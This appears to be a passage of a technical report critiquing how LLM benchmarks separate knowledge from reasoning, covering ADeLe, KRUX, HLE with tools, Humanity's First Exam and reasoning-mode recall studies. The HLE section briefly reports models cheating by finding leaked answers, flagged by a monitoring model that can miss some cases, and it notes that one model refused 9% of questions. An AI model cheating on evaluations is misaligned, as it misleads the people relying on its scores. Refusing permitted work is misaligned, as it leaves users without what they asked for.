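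The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. DeepSeek's reasoning models were built on different base models from Meta's, with different training text. The researchers had the ordinary models write out their steps too, but limited them to 2,000 tokens per answer, compared with 16,384 for the reasoning models. Some of the reasoning models' advantage on long problems may come from this higher limit. The limit explains the knowledge gap between large and small models less well, since extra tokens don't supply a fact that a model never learned.

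### One label per question in medicine

Medical benchmarks have the same mixture of demands. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) labeled each question in 11 biomedical benchmarks as depending mainly on knowledge or mainly on reasoning. To do this, they trained PubMedBERT, a small language model specialized in biomedical text, as a classifier. Their training labels came from MedXpertQA, a medical benchmark whose experts had marked 1,861 questions as reasoning and 589 as knowledge.

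The classifier labeled 32.8% of the questions as reasoning-heavy. Models consistently scored lower on these than on the knowledge questions. For example, HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model, scored 56.9% on knowledge and 44.8% on reasoning.

On 100 held-out questions, split evenly between the two types, the classifier matched the original labels 81% of the time and a medical expert matched them 79%. With only 100 questions, a two-point gap could easily be due to chance, but the classifier seems to be about as good as one expert. An 81% match corresponds to a kappa of about 0.62, somewhat below what trained raters usually reach on school and university exams.

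Reasoning questions tend to be longer, and a formula that used only the number of words in a question matched 72% of the labels, nearly as many as the classifier did. The classifier may therefore have partly learned to recognize long case descriptions.

The 32.8% is also less exact than it looks. Thapa and colleagues took 100 questions from outside MedXpertQA, 50 from each predicted group, and an expert who couldn't see the predictions agreed with 85. If the 15 disagreements were spread evenly, 15% of each group would be mislabeled, and the true share of reasoning questions would be

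0.328 × 0.85 + 0.672 × 0.15 ≈ 0.38

The reasoning share would be about 53% if all 15 were reasoning questions that the classifier had called knowledge, and about 23% if all 15 were errors in the other direction. Both figures depend on the expert being correct and the sample being typical. Knowledge questions are still the majority under most of these assumptions, but "about a third" is only a rough estimate of the reasoning share.

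Some labels are also debatable, because the thinking a question requires depends on who answers it, as with Palmer and Devitt's questions. For example, one question asks why genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is, matters less in human evolution now than it did twenty thousand years ago. The team lists it as knowledge-heavy, but a student could work out the answer from the fact that chance has less effect in a large population.

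The score gap doesn't show that reasoning caused the extra errors, because case questions may also require rarer facts. ADeLe, for example, rates its patient question 5 for applied-science knowledge. One label per question can't separate these explanations. A fairer comparison would use reasoning-heavy and knowledge-heavy questions that require equally obscure facts.

### Checking the ratings against people

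Five of the paper's authors checked GPT-4o's ratings in ADeLe. They took 50 questions for each scale, 900 in all, and three of the five rated each question independently. They then discussed the questions on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled smaller differences by majority vote. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the human raters before discussion, and 0.86 between GPT-4o and their final ratings.

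These figures are values of r_WG, an index that compares the spread of ratings with the spread expected if raters picked levels at random:

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings) / (variance of random ratings)

With six levels, random ratings have a variance of 35/12, or about 2.92. Two ratings one level apart have a variance of 0.5, which gives an r_WG of 0.83. The average could therefore be 0.86 even if GPT-4o and the authors were one level apart on most questions. This level of agreement is enough to distinguish GSM8K from an olympiad, but the two halves of OlymMATH differ by only about one level.

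Agreement was lowest, at 0.75, for applied-science knowledge, the scale that matters most for medicine. The authors gave one question about the results of fertilization a 0 on that scale, while GPT-4o gave it a 4. The difference may come only from whether each rater classed the topic as medicine or biology.

The results don't depend heavily on GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3, whose agreement with the human raters averaged 0.83. When they shuffled the answer options of 200 questions, GPT-4o's new ratings closely matched its old ones (r_WG = 0.92). The human raters were all authors of the study and said that some questions were beyond their expertise, so outside specialists might have rated those questions differently.

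*MediQAl* (2025), a French medical benchmark, used automatic labels to divide its questions into "understanding" and "reasoning". Its creators reviewed 858 of them by hand and found 72 (8.4%) explicitly mislabeled. This rate isn't comparable to the 15% disagreement in Thapa and colleagues' test if the reviewers could see the labels and so tended to accept doubtful ones.

### Scales built around people

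ADeLe's levels refer to human performance. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. More generally, the team aimed for about one person in 10^(l−1) to be able to answer a question at level l, or about one in a thousand at level 4. They treated this as a rule of thumb and did not test the questions on people.

The rule brings back the confusion between demand and difficulty that Hess warned raters about. A question can move up a knowledge scale just because few people know the answer. That makes some sense for knowledge, since rarity is much of what makes a fact hard to recall, but less for reasoning, since most people may fail a problem because its notation is unfamiliar rather than because it needs more steps.

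How few people know a fact is also a poor guide to whether a model can recall it. HLE's hummingbird question would probably get a high rating for natural-science knowledge, even if a model had learned the answer in training. The atypicality rating is meant to allow for this, but GPT-4o estimated it from the question alone, and nobody checked the tested models' training text.

If questions that demand more knowledge also demand more reasoning, an evaluator can't easily tell which demand caused a failure. Zhou and colleagues report mostly low or moderate correlations between the scales. The only two correlations above 0.8 involve the scale for abstraction and learning, which is closely related to logical reasoning and to scales for monitoring one's own thinking. Ratings for everyday and social-science knowledge tend to fall as those for logical and quantitative reasoning rise.

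But these correlations may understate the link between knowledge and reasoning demands, because the knowledge scales are divided by subject. A law question usually scores near zero for chemistry, however much knowledge it demands overall. In the table above, the highest knowledge rating rises from 1 to 3 to 5 across the three questions, while logical reasoning rises from 1 to 2 to 3. No single knowledge scale shows that pattern. Three illustrative questions are too few to show whether the correlations understate the link, but comparing each question's highest knowledge rating with its reasoning rating would be a better test than comparing each subject separately.

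### What successful prediction shows

If the scales capture what makes questions hard for models, they should predict which questions a model will get right. For each of the 15 models, the team trained a statistical predictor on the 19 numbers. They measured each predictor's accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

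The table gives averages over the models, with higher-scoring models weighted more heavily. For the second column, the predictor was trained on other questions from the same tasks. For the third, it was trained on no questions from the same task, and for the fourth, on none from the same benchmark.

| Information used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
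| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One overall difficulty rating from GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The question's text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The ratings did as well as the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks and better on new ones, with a tiny fraction of the computation. They also far outperformed ratings based on Bloom's taxonomy, which reached only 0.66 on familiar tasks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a general audience, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which isn't a percentage of correct predictions. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for o1, the strongest model tested. Zhou and colleagues think o1 was harder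 to predict partly because the collection had too few questions that were difficult for it. This shortage is likely to be worse for current models unless evaluators add harder questions and extend the scales.

Accurate predictions help people decide whether to trust a model with a task, but they are weak evidence that a scale called "logical reasoning" measures logical reasoning. The word count in Thapa and colleagues' study predicted expert labels fairly well without measuring reasoning. In ADeLe, a single difficulty rating predicted results on new benchmarks almost as well as the full set, scoring within 0.05 of it. The most useful of the 19 numbers was the rating for how much a question requires people to know the limits of their own knowledge. GPT-4o may have given high ratings on that scale to questions where its own answers were uncertain, and those questions would be hard for other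 models too.

The profiles are somewhat better evidence for the names. Larger models gained mainly on the knowledge scales, and reasoning models on the logical and quantitative ones, as one would expect if the names were right. A single difficulty rating couldn't show that pattern. But reasoning models also gained on questions about other people's minds, which the researchers had not expected, so the scales may share something that their names don't describe. A more direct test would change only one demand, for example by giving the model the specialist facts without changing the reasoning steps.

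## What happens to scores when facts are supplied or questions are altered?

An evaluator can check what a question tests by changing it and seeing whether the score changes. The evaluator can supply the facts the model needs, so that missing knowledge no longer explains a wrong answer. The evaluator can also change the numbers, names or options but keep the solution method the same, so that a remembered answer no longer earns credit.

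### Supplying the facts

In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) supplied facts through a procedure they call KRUX. A source model writes out its reasoning on a science question. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, then rewrites each general fact in that reasoning as a separate sentence, leaving out the details of the question. The researchers give the model they are testing the list of facts, followed by the question.

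They tested two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and versions of each that they had trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions in mathematics, science, or both. This training made the models reason at length before answering. The table gives the percentage correct on GPQA, the set of hard science questions, when the facts came from the tested model's own working and when they came from DeepSeek-R1's. The trained versions in the table are those trained on both subjects.

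| Model | Own facts | DeepSeek-R1's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 34.2 | 47.2 |
| Qwen with reasoning training | 40.8 | 54.5 |
| Llama | 29.1 | 43.6 |
| Llama with reasoning training | 39.4 | 54.7 |

Without a list, the original Qwen scored 35.3% and the original Llama 28.1%, so a list of their own facts made almost no difference. DeepSeek-R1's facts raised those scores by 12 and 15 points, respectively. On LabBench, a set of laboratory biology questions, each model gained about nine points. On both benchmarks, the original models with DeepSeek-R1's facts outscored the reasoning-trained versions without them.

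Better facts and reasoning training had nearly additive effects on GPQA. Qwen's baseline score was 34.2%. Better facts alone added 13.0 points, training alone added 6.6, and the two together added 20.2, slightly more than the sum of 19.6. For Llama, the separate gains summed to 24.9 points and the combined gain was 25.7. If the training had helped only by supplying missing facts, it should have added little when the facts were already provided. On LabBench, the benefit of training was less consistent, and the version of Qwen trained only on mathematics did no better than the original when both had DeepSeek-R1's facts.

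Even with those facts, the best versions missed about 45% of the GPQA questions. Some of these errors may come from incomplete or incorrect lists rather than faulty reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 gets some questions wrong, and its working on those may lack the decisive fact or contain a false one. Much larger models can recall more facts than these two did, so they may gain less from the same lists.

### Lists that give away too much

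A supplied fact can also include some of the reasoning needed to answer a question. One GPQA question describes a treatment for a genetic disease in which a molecule called a morpholino makes the cell skip a faulty section of a gene. The test-taker must choose which of four things the treatment does not involve: a lariat, antisense, R-loops or a polyA tail. The facts from DeepSeek-R1's working include statements that R-loops "are not directly involved" in the relevant kind of splicing and that adding a polyA tail is unrelated to exon skipping. Other statements connect antisense and lariats with the process. A reader who knows no biology could use these facts to narrow the four options to two.

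The list from Qwen's own working is even more explicit. It includes the statement that using a morpholino to induce exon skipping does not involve R-loops, which answers the question.

Li and colleagues checked for this problem by inspecting lists from 300 samples of working, and judged that none gave away an answer. They were also reassured that a model's score barely changed when it received its own facts. This second check is weak because a model that reads its own conclusion will usually repeat it, right or wrong, so its score would stay the same even if every list gave the answer away. The check therefore can't detect the main risk, which is that a stronger model's conclusions reach a weaker one.

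Another check mixed each list with facts from five other questions in the same subject. On MMLU-Pro, the gain from DeepSeek-R1's facts fell from 9.8 points to 5.9 for Qwen, and from 12.8 to 10.4 for Llama. The models could evidently pick out useful facts from a longer list, but that list still contained the original sentences and any hints in them. Deleting every sentence that mentions an answer option would be a harder test. The gains persisted when two other models extracted the facts, so they are unlikely to depend on how one particular model does it.

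### Knowing a fact and retrieving it

When a supplied fact helps, the model may never have learned it, or it may have learned it but failed to retrieve it. Li and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by turning facts from the mathematics-trained models' written reasoning into multiple-choice questions. On the facts from GPQA, the original Qwen answered 72.3% of these questions correctly and its mathematics-trained version 73.0%. For Llama, the figures were 70.9% and 68.9%, so training on mathematics had apparently taught the models little new science.

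Yet the mathematics-trained Qwen wrote down more useful facts than the original. When the researchers gave those facts to the original Qwen, it scored 63.7% on MMLU-Pro, up from 59.0% with its own facts. They conclude that writing out long reasoning helps a model retrieve knowledge it already has.

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence has two gaps. The short factual questions were multiple-choice, and recognizing a fact is easier than recalling it. The mathematics-trained version also answered more of the original questions correctly, so its list may have included more of the right conclusions.

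If the finding is right, a higher score in reasoning mode can come partly from better recall, which complicates another part of the same study. To collect questions that need reasoning, Li and colleagues ran two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, at low and high reasoning effort. They kept 1,260 questions that at least one model missed at low effort and answered correctly at high effort. They attributed the difference to reasoning because a model has the same parametric knowledge at both settings. In a sample of 80 cases, they judged that 90% of the low-effort failures came from insufficient reasoning.

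Some of those questions may instead have required a fact that the model could recall only after a longer search of its memory. The model may have answered others correctly by luck, since a model that gets a question right half the time at either effort level will fail at low effort and succeed at high effort in a quarter of paired attempts. The collection does lean heavily toward calculation, as 93% of the questions contain the kind of numbers that usually imply it.

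### Humanity's Last Exam with and without search

Web search is a less controlled way of supplying facts, and developers often publish HLE scores with and without it. *HLE With Tools*, LLM Reference's page of published scores, lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 at 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them, as reported by DeepSeek and recorded in October 2026. A third-party summary of HLE results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, gives 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them.

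The gaps are 17.3 and 7.9 points. Both are well outside sampling error, since Scale Labs gives margins of about two points either way for scores in this range. Tools repaired a net 30% of DeepSeek's errors and 18% of Claude's. The word "net" matters because a search can also mislead a model:

score with tools − score without = share newly right − share newly wrong

A gap of eight points could mean that tools fixed 8% of the answers and spoiled none, or fixed 12% and spoiled 4%.

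Besides supplying missing facts, a search can turn up the answer to a problem that was meant to require a derivation, or a worked solution to a similar problem, which leaves the model with less reasoning to do. These gaps therefore do not measure the share of HLE that tests recall.

To keep the model from finding HLE answers online, Anthropic blocked known websites that discuss HLE and had another Claude model read the records of each attempt and flag answers that seemed to come from such sources. Confirmed cases counted as wrong. Such checks can miss cases. In the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lowered the score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved detector found three more cases of cheating, or 0.12% of HLE's questions. However, a detector for leaked HLE answers isn't designed to flag a textbook page that explains the method.

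"Tools" often means more than search. Claude Mythos Preview could also run code. In the question about two tokens on a graph, a program could try every small graph and show which ones make all placements equally likely, without looking up a fact or finding the argument. The model could also work through up to three million tokens of text in total by condensing its notes along the way, so some of its gain may come from more time to think. DeepSeek's published table doesn't describe its tools, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between the two gaps comes from the models and how much from the tools.

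The gap can also understate recall, because HLE's organizers had already removed questions that were easy to look up, and a search can miss obscure sources. For a cleaner comparison, an evaluator could test the same model four times under the same token limit (with no tools, search only, code only, and both) and publish the result for each question.

Scores from different sources are also hard to compare. Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* says that other rankings often mix scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only questions. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE's questions in independent tests. If a model refuses more often in one setting than in the other, the gap between its scores will change for reasons unrelated to knowledge or reasoning.

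### Changing the question

In the gas problem, an evaluator can double the amount of gas to four moles without changing the volume or temperature. The method is the same and the arithmetic is no harder, but the pressure is now 2.00 atmospheres, so a model that answers "1.0" from memory gets no credit.

The choice of numbers matters. Three moles in 31 litres at 415 kelvin would defeat memory just as well, but the calculation is now

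3 × 0.0821 × 415 / 31 ≈ 3.30

and a test-taker is more likely to slip. A lower score on that version could come from the arithmetic alone. Even the simple version is not proof against memory, because someone who remembers the original answer can double it.

Unlike this design, Abdaljalil and colleagues' question pairs, such as the gas and acid problems, change the required knowledge as well as the wording.

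Mirzadeh and colleagues popularized altered questions in 2024 with GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K's grade-school word problems. Models of that time often did worse on the new versions. Current models can be very consistent on simple symbolic questions. In a November 2026 test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a 98.3% chance of correctly answering four versions of such a question four times each.

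Some evaluators replace the correct option with "none of the others", which blocks recognition more reliably than it blocks recall. Suppose the options for the original gas problem are 0.01, 0.1, 10, 100 and "none of the others". A model that remembers that the answer is 1 can notice that it is missing and choose the last option without calculating anything.

Replacing the correct option with "none of the others" also changes how errors count. A model that mistakenly gets 3.7 won't find that number in the list either, so it may choose "none of the others" and earn the mark. Another model may calculate correctly and still pick 10, because options like "none of the others" were seldom right in the tests it learned from. A model can therefore reason well and still score lower after this change, or keep its score without reasoning well. Asking the model to write its answer as well would reveal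 both problems.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the test on which GPT-6.2 Astra did so well. The test, from a team at Google, has 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants, which keep the same task but rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout of a picture. About 58% of the questions include an image. One, for example, shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

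The team wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of several leading models got wrong at least once. Four people then tried each original question without tools, and the team kept a family only if at least three of them solved its original. People were right 90.8% of the time on the remaining originals.

Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to every question from each of 18 models. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The main, much stricter measure is the chance that a model answers all four versions of a question correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

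The team estimates this chance from the six answers. If c of the six answers to one version are right, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. The score for a family is the product of these values for its four versions. A model with six right answers on three versions and five on the fourth has 23 of 24 answers right, or 96%. Its family score is only C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or one third.

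A fall from about 97% to 86% is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't mean that altering a question lowered the models' accuracy by 11 points. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 answers for a family would be right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). If a model always passed 97% of the questions and always failed the other 3%, it would pass all four questions in a family about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The best models are closer to the second case, with errors concentrated on a few questions.

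The originals were also about as hard as the variants. For each of the 12 best models, the chance of four right answers in a row differed by at most 4.5 points between originals and variants. This is expected, because the originals were new too, so no model had an old answer to remember. The benchmark is good evidence that models are inconsistent on easy questions, but it provides little evidence about whether they score well on older benchmarks by remembering answers.

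The failures also don't look like missing skills. A model that can't do a task at all should fail every version of it, but when one of the 12 best models failed a family, it usually gave wrong answers to only one of the four versions. Different models also tended to fail the same version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with only 11 wrong answers across the other three versions combined. Something about the variant made it harder for models, although the team had checked that the task was the same and the answer unambiguous. We don't know whether it was also harder for people, because they tried only the originals.

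An AI judge sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% to visual errors, such as miscounting objects. In 8%, the model gave the answer to a familiar puzzle although a key detail had changed, or accepted a false premise. These are the clearest cases of recall leading to a wrong answer, and they make up less than 1% of all the 18 models' answers. A second AI judge largely agreed about the causes, but no person systematically checked the labels.

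Longer reasoning helped with text far more than with images. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort cut its score on mathematical and symbolic questions from 97.5% to 55.1%, but on vision questions only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Retrieving a stored answer shouldn't require that much extra reasoning, so the model probably worked out most of the symbolic answers. Li and colleagues found that long reasoning also aids recall, but this matters less here because the symbolic questions require almost no specialist facts.

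### Combining supplied facts with altered questions

Li and colleagues supplied facts and Kelly and colleagues altered questions, but neither study did both. Testing a model with and without the facts, on both the original and the altered questions, gives four scores. The scores below are invented, and each is the percentage of correct answers on a set of science questions that the model may have seen in training.

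| | Original question | Altered question |
|---|---|---|
| No facts supplied | 70 | 50 |
| Facts supplied | 85 | 75 |

The 70 is an ordinary benchmark score, which may reflect any mixture of remembered answers, remembered facts and reasoning. The 85 shows that the model can use facts it lacked or failed to retrieve, but remembered answers may still be raising the score. The 50 is a better estimate of how the model would do on new questions of this kind when it has to rely on its own knowledge. The 75 comes closest to measuring reasoning alone. Missing facts and forgotten answers don't easily explain the 25% of questions the model still gets wrong.

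The four scores together can also test whether memory explains the drop from original to altered questions. Suppose the model remembers the answers to a share m of the originals, and works out the rest as successfully as it works out the altered questions. Then

original = m + (1 − m) × altered

m = (original − altered) / (1 − altered)

This has the same form as the correction for guessing, with remembered answers in place of lucky guesses. Without supplied facts, m is 0.20/0.50, or 40%, and with them it is 0.10/0.25, also 40%. Supplying facts shouldn't change how many answers the model has memorized, so the matching values support memory as the explanation.

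Harder arithmetic would produce a different pattern. Suppose the model remembers no answers, but the new numbers cause it to get wrong two in seven of the questions it would otherwise get right. Its score without facts would still fall from 70 to 50, but its score with facts would fall from 85 to about 61, rather than 75. Supplying facts would therefore slightly widen the gap between original and altered questions, instead of narrowing it as it would under the memory explanation.

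Real results will seldom be this clear. A model may be more likely to have memorized the easy questions, which it could have solved anyway, and the formula would then understate how many answers it remembers. A model may also misread an altered question by overlooking the changed detail. If it did so equally often with and without the facts, the table would look much as it would if the alteration had made the arithmetic harder. But a model may overlook the change because it knows the original question so well. It then gives a wrong answer from memory to a question it could have solved, and the altered score understates its reasoning. Reading the wrong answers can help identify these cases, since a model that has relied on memory will often give the original answer.

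Some answers are wrong for reasons other than method. Kelly and colleagues' judge found 132 failures in carrying out simple text procedures, nearly all by small models. In 42 of them, the response reached the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

Random variation is a serious problem for a design with four scores, because each has its own sampling error. In the invented table, the score drops 20 points without facts and 10 with them, so the test depends on the 10-point difference between those drops. If the four scores are independent and each cell has 200 questions, that difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the true difference could easily be zero. With 1,000 questions per cell, the margin shrinks to between five and six points.

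The way an evaluator picks questions can by itself cause scores to drop. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each of 500 questions right and remembers none of the answers. If the evaluator alters only the 400 or so questions the model answered correctly, the model's score on them will fall from 100% to about 80%, even if the alterations make them no harder. Rerunning the original versions of those questions would reveal the mistake, because the model's score on them would also fall to about 80%.

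## Can a model's reasoning steps show how it reached an answer?

Many current language models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Evaluators can read these steps or compare scores with the mode on and off, and both provide evidence that a closed answer alone does not. If reasoning mode raises the score on a question, evaluators often infer that the question measures reasoning.

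Averages over many benchmarks give this inference some support. Wang and colleagues divided 24 benchmarks into knowledge-centric and reasoning-centric groups, then tested 16 models on them with and without an instruction to work step by step. The instruction raised the average reasoning score of 14 models, which would rarely happen by chance (p = 0.008). It raised the average knowledge score of nine, close to the eight expected by chance. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, rose from 38.6% to 83.3% on MathQA, which contains mathematics word problems, but only from 39.9% to 40.5% on BioMixQA, which contains biomedical fact questions.

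A gain on a single benchmark is less reliable evidence. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 51.5% to 81.0% on SciQ, a set of science questions in the knowledge-centric group. Some of that gain may come from better-formatted answers, since much smaller models scored above 85% on SciQ without the instruction. Reasoning mode can also help a model recall a fact, and in that case a higher score isn't evidence that the model reasoned its way to the answer.

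### How extra text helps a model recall facts

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which all let users switch reasoning on or off. The switch does not change the knowledge stored in a model's parameters. They asked the models the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified, the recall test described earlier, and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, which follow fixed templates and ask for a single fact. The models could not search the web.

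The researchers sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If c of n sampled answers are right, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

A model that answers a question correctly in two of 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@50 of about 75%. Pass@50 therefore shows whether a model can produce a fact at all, even if it rarely does.

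Reasoning mode raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and the benefit was often larger at high k. Pass@k nearly doubled for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified. Some of the benefit at high k could come from more varied guesses, because a hundred different guesses at a year will often include the right one. But accuracy also improved on single attempts, which more varied guesses explain less well.

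The gains don't seem to come from breaking complex questions into parts. About 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions need only one fact. The complex questions, meaning the rest plus any others the benchmark's creators labeled as requiring reasoning, did not benefit more than the simple ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the researchers could not rule out that the complex questions gained nothing. There were few complex questions, so the researchers could have missed a moderate difference.

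Gekhman and colleagues then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for the cause. First they replaced the model's reasoning steps with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match their length. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so the repeated sentence provided extra computation without useful content. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the gain doesn't come just from turning on reasoning mode. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

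One question was when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted the chemist Mary Engle Pennington. Without reasoning, the model answered 2019. With reasoning, it restated the question, planned a web search it could not carry out, and correctly answered 2018. It also answered 2018 after a long run of filler text, but not after a single "Let me think."

The other cause is that related facts make the answer easier to recall, which Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming. They extracted the facts from the model's steps and removed any statement that linked the question to the correct answer or to the model's own answer. Their lists are therefore less likely to reveal the answer than the ones Li and colleagues supplied, some of which did. With reasoning off, the model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of similar length. When the researchers replaced the reasoning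 text with the facts on EntityQuestions, the model did as well as with full reasoning and used much less computation.

When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, the model gave a wrong name. In reasoning mode, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. It also answered Birendra when the researchers gave it the list of facts without the statement about the tenth king. When they gave it filler instead, it named the seventh king. This example is not pure recall, because the model has to keep its place in the list, but the listed facts don't logically imply the tenth name.

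Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to recalled facts, but extra computation may matter more when a model has only one attempt. Elsewhere they report that ordinary reasoning averaged 27.9% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. If those averages cover the same questions, filler alone produced about three-quarters of the gain on SimpleQA Verified and seven-eighths on EntityQuestions.

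False facts recalled in the reasoning steps can also mislead a model. The researchers used a model with web search to check each fact. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when every checked fact was true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably produce both more invented facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. They plotted each question's accuracy with false facts against its accuracy with only true ones. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86; a slope of 1 would mean no effect.

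These slopes are weaker evidence than the raw percentages suggest. Some accuracies were calculated from as few as ten answers, and imprecise values on the horizontal axis flatten a fitted line even when false facts do no harm. However, the practical result also suggests that false facts do harm. Keeping only the attempts that recalled facts and got them all right would raise expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

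### Gains on matched science problems

If reasoning mode can improve both recall and reasoning, an evaluator needs a way to tell which one caused a gain. Abdaljalil and colleagues designed ISOSCI to do this with 144 pairs of science problems. Like the gas and acid problems from the first section, the problems in each pair share a solution procedure but require different knowledge. The argument is that reasoning mode should help with both problems in a pair if it improves the procedure, but with only one if it improves recall of a particular formula.

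The team took most of its starting problems from existing benchmarks and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a counterpart to each one in another science. Three models then rated each pair for matching logic, separate knowledge, similar difficulty and completeness. Of 429 candidate pairs, 217 passed, and the team kept 144 to balance the subjects.

Abdaljalil and colleagues made five comparisons between a reasoning and a standard configuration. Two switched reasoning on and off in the same model, Qwen3-32B or Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other three compared different models, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. A problem counted as a gain if the reasoning configuration got it right and the standard one got it wrong. Across the five comparisons, 69 pairs of problems included at least one gain. In 63 of these pairs only one problem was a gain, and in six both were. They conclude that 91.3% of the gains depended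 on knowledge.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the percentage, as a calculation that the paper does not include makes clear. Suppose gains have nothing to do with knowledge or structure, and each problem independently has a probability g of showing one. The chance of a gain on exactly one member is 2g(1 − g), and the chance of a gain on both is g². The expected share of gains on one member only is

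2g(1 − g) / [2g(1 − g) + g²] = 2(1 − g) / (2 − g)

The 63 single gains and six double gains add up to 75 gains in 1,440 problem comparisons, so g is about 0.05 and the formula gives about 97%. Because gains were rare, nearly all would fall on only one member of a pair even if they were random.

The observed share is slightly below that figure, so double gains were more common than independence predicts. Calculating g separately for each comparison gives about 2.3 expected double gains, compared with the six observed. Six or more would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. If anything, this points toward a shared effect of reasoning. But the members of a pair also resemble each other in difficulty and format, which could make gains occur together too.

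Abdaljalil and colleagues call the ratio "a conservative upper bound on knowledge-dependence". A model may already solve the gas problem without reasoning mode but miss the acid problem. If reasoning mode helps it handle both better, only the acid problem can count as a gain, and the ratio attributes that gain to knowledge.

This limit matters a lot for strong models. With reasoning off, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 62.2% of the problems. If its errors were independent within pairs, it would miss exactly one member of about 47% of pairs and both members of about 14%. A reasoning mode that fixed every error would then improve only one member in 77% of the improved pairs (47/(47 + 14)). The method would label most of those gains knowledge-dependent, whatever their cause.

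Some of the gains may not be real improvements. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B gained 21 right answers and lost 20, while Gemini gained 8 and lost 9. Each configuration answered each problem only once, so random variation would produce changes in both directions. Qwen3-32B also gave no usable answer to 88 problems with reasoning on and 86 with it off, often because it ran out of tokens, and these counted as errors.

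Both configurations also received an instruction to think step by step. In a sample of 20 response pairs, the final responses were about equally long with reasoning on or off. The comparison therefore measures what a separate block of reasoning adds to an answer that already includes worked steps, which may be very little on problems of three to five steps.

The pairs aren't always well matched either. In one example pair printed in the paper, both problems ask for the probability that a sample average falls within a given range. The first is about oxygen intake and the second about salt solutions, but both require the same theorem from statistics, so they don't test separate knowledge. The answer key also gives 0.6247 for both, which is correct only for the oxygen problem. The salt problem has a mean of 0.850, a standard deviation of 0.042, a sample of 36 and a range from 0.836 to 0.859.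 The standard error is 0.042/√36 = 0.007, so the range runs from 2 standard errors below the mean to about 1.29 above it, and the probability is about 0.878. A model that reasons correctly on both problems therefore gets credit for only one.

A fairer test would sample each problem many times in both settings, then compare double gains in the matched pairs with those in randomly shuffled pairs. For now, the experiments with filler and recalled facts are much better evidence that reasoning mode helps recall.

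### Written steps as a report of the process

A model's reasoning steps are a less direct record of how it reached an answer than they seem. Developers train models to produce right answers, and text that helps with this doesn't have to describe how the model reached them. Evaluators who can't infer the process from a change in score may still hope to learn it from the steps, an aim similar to that of think-aloud interviews with people.

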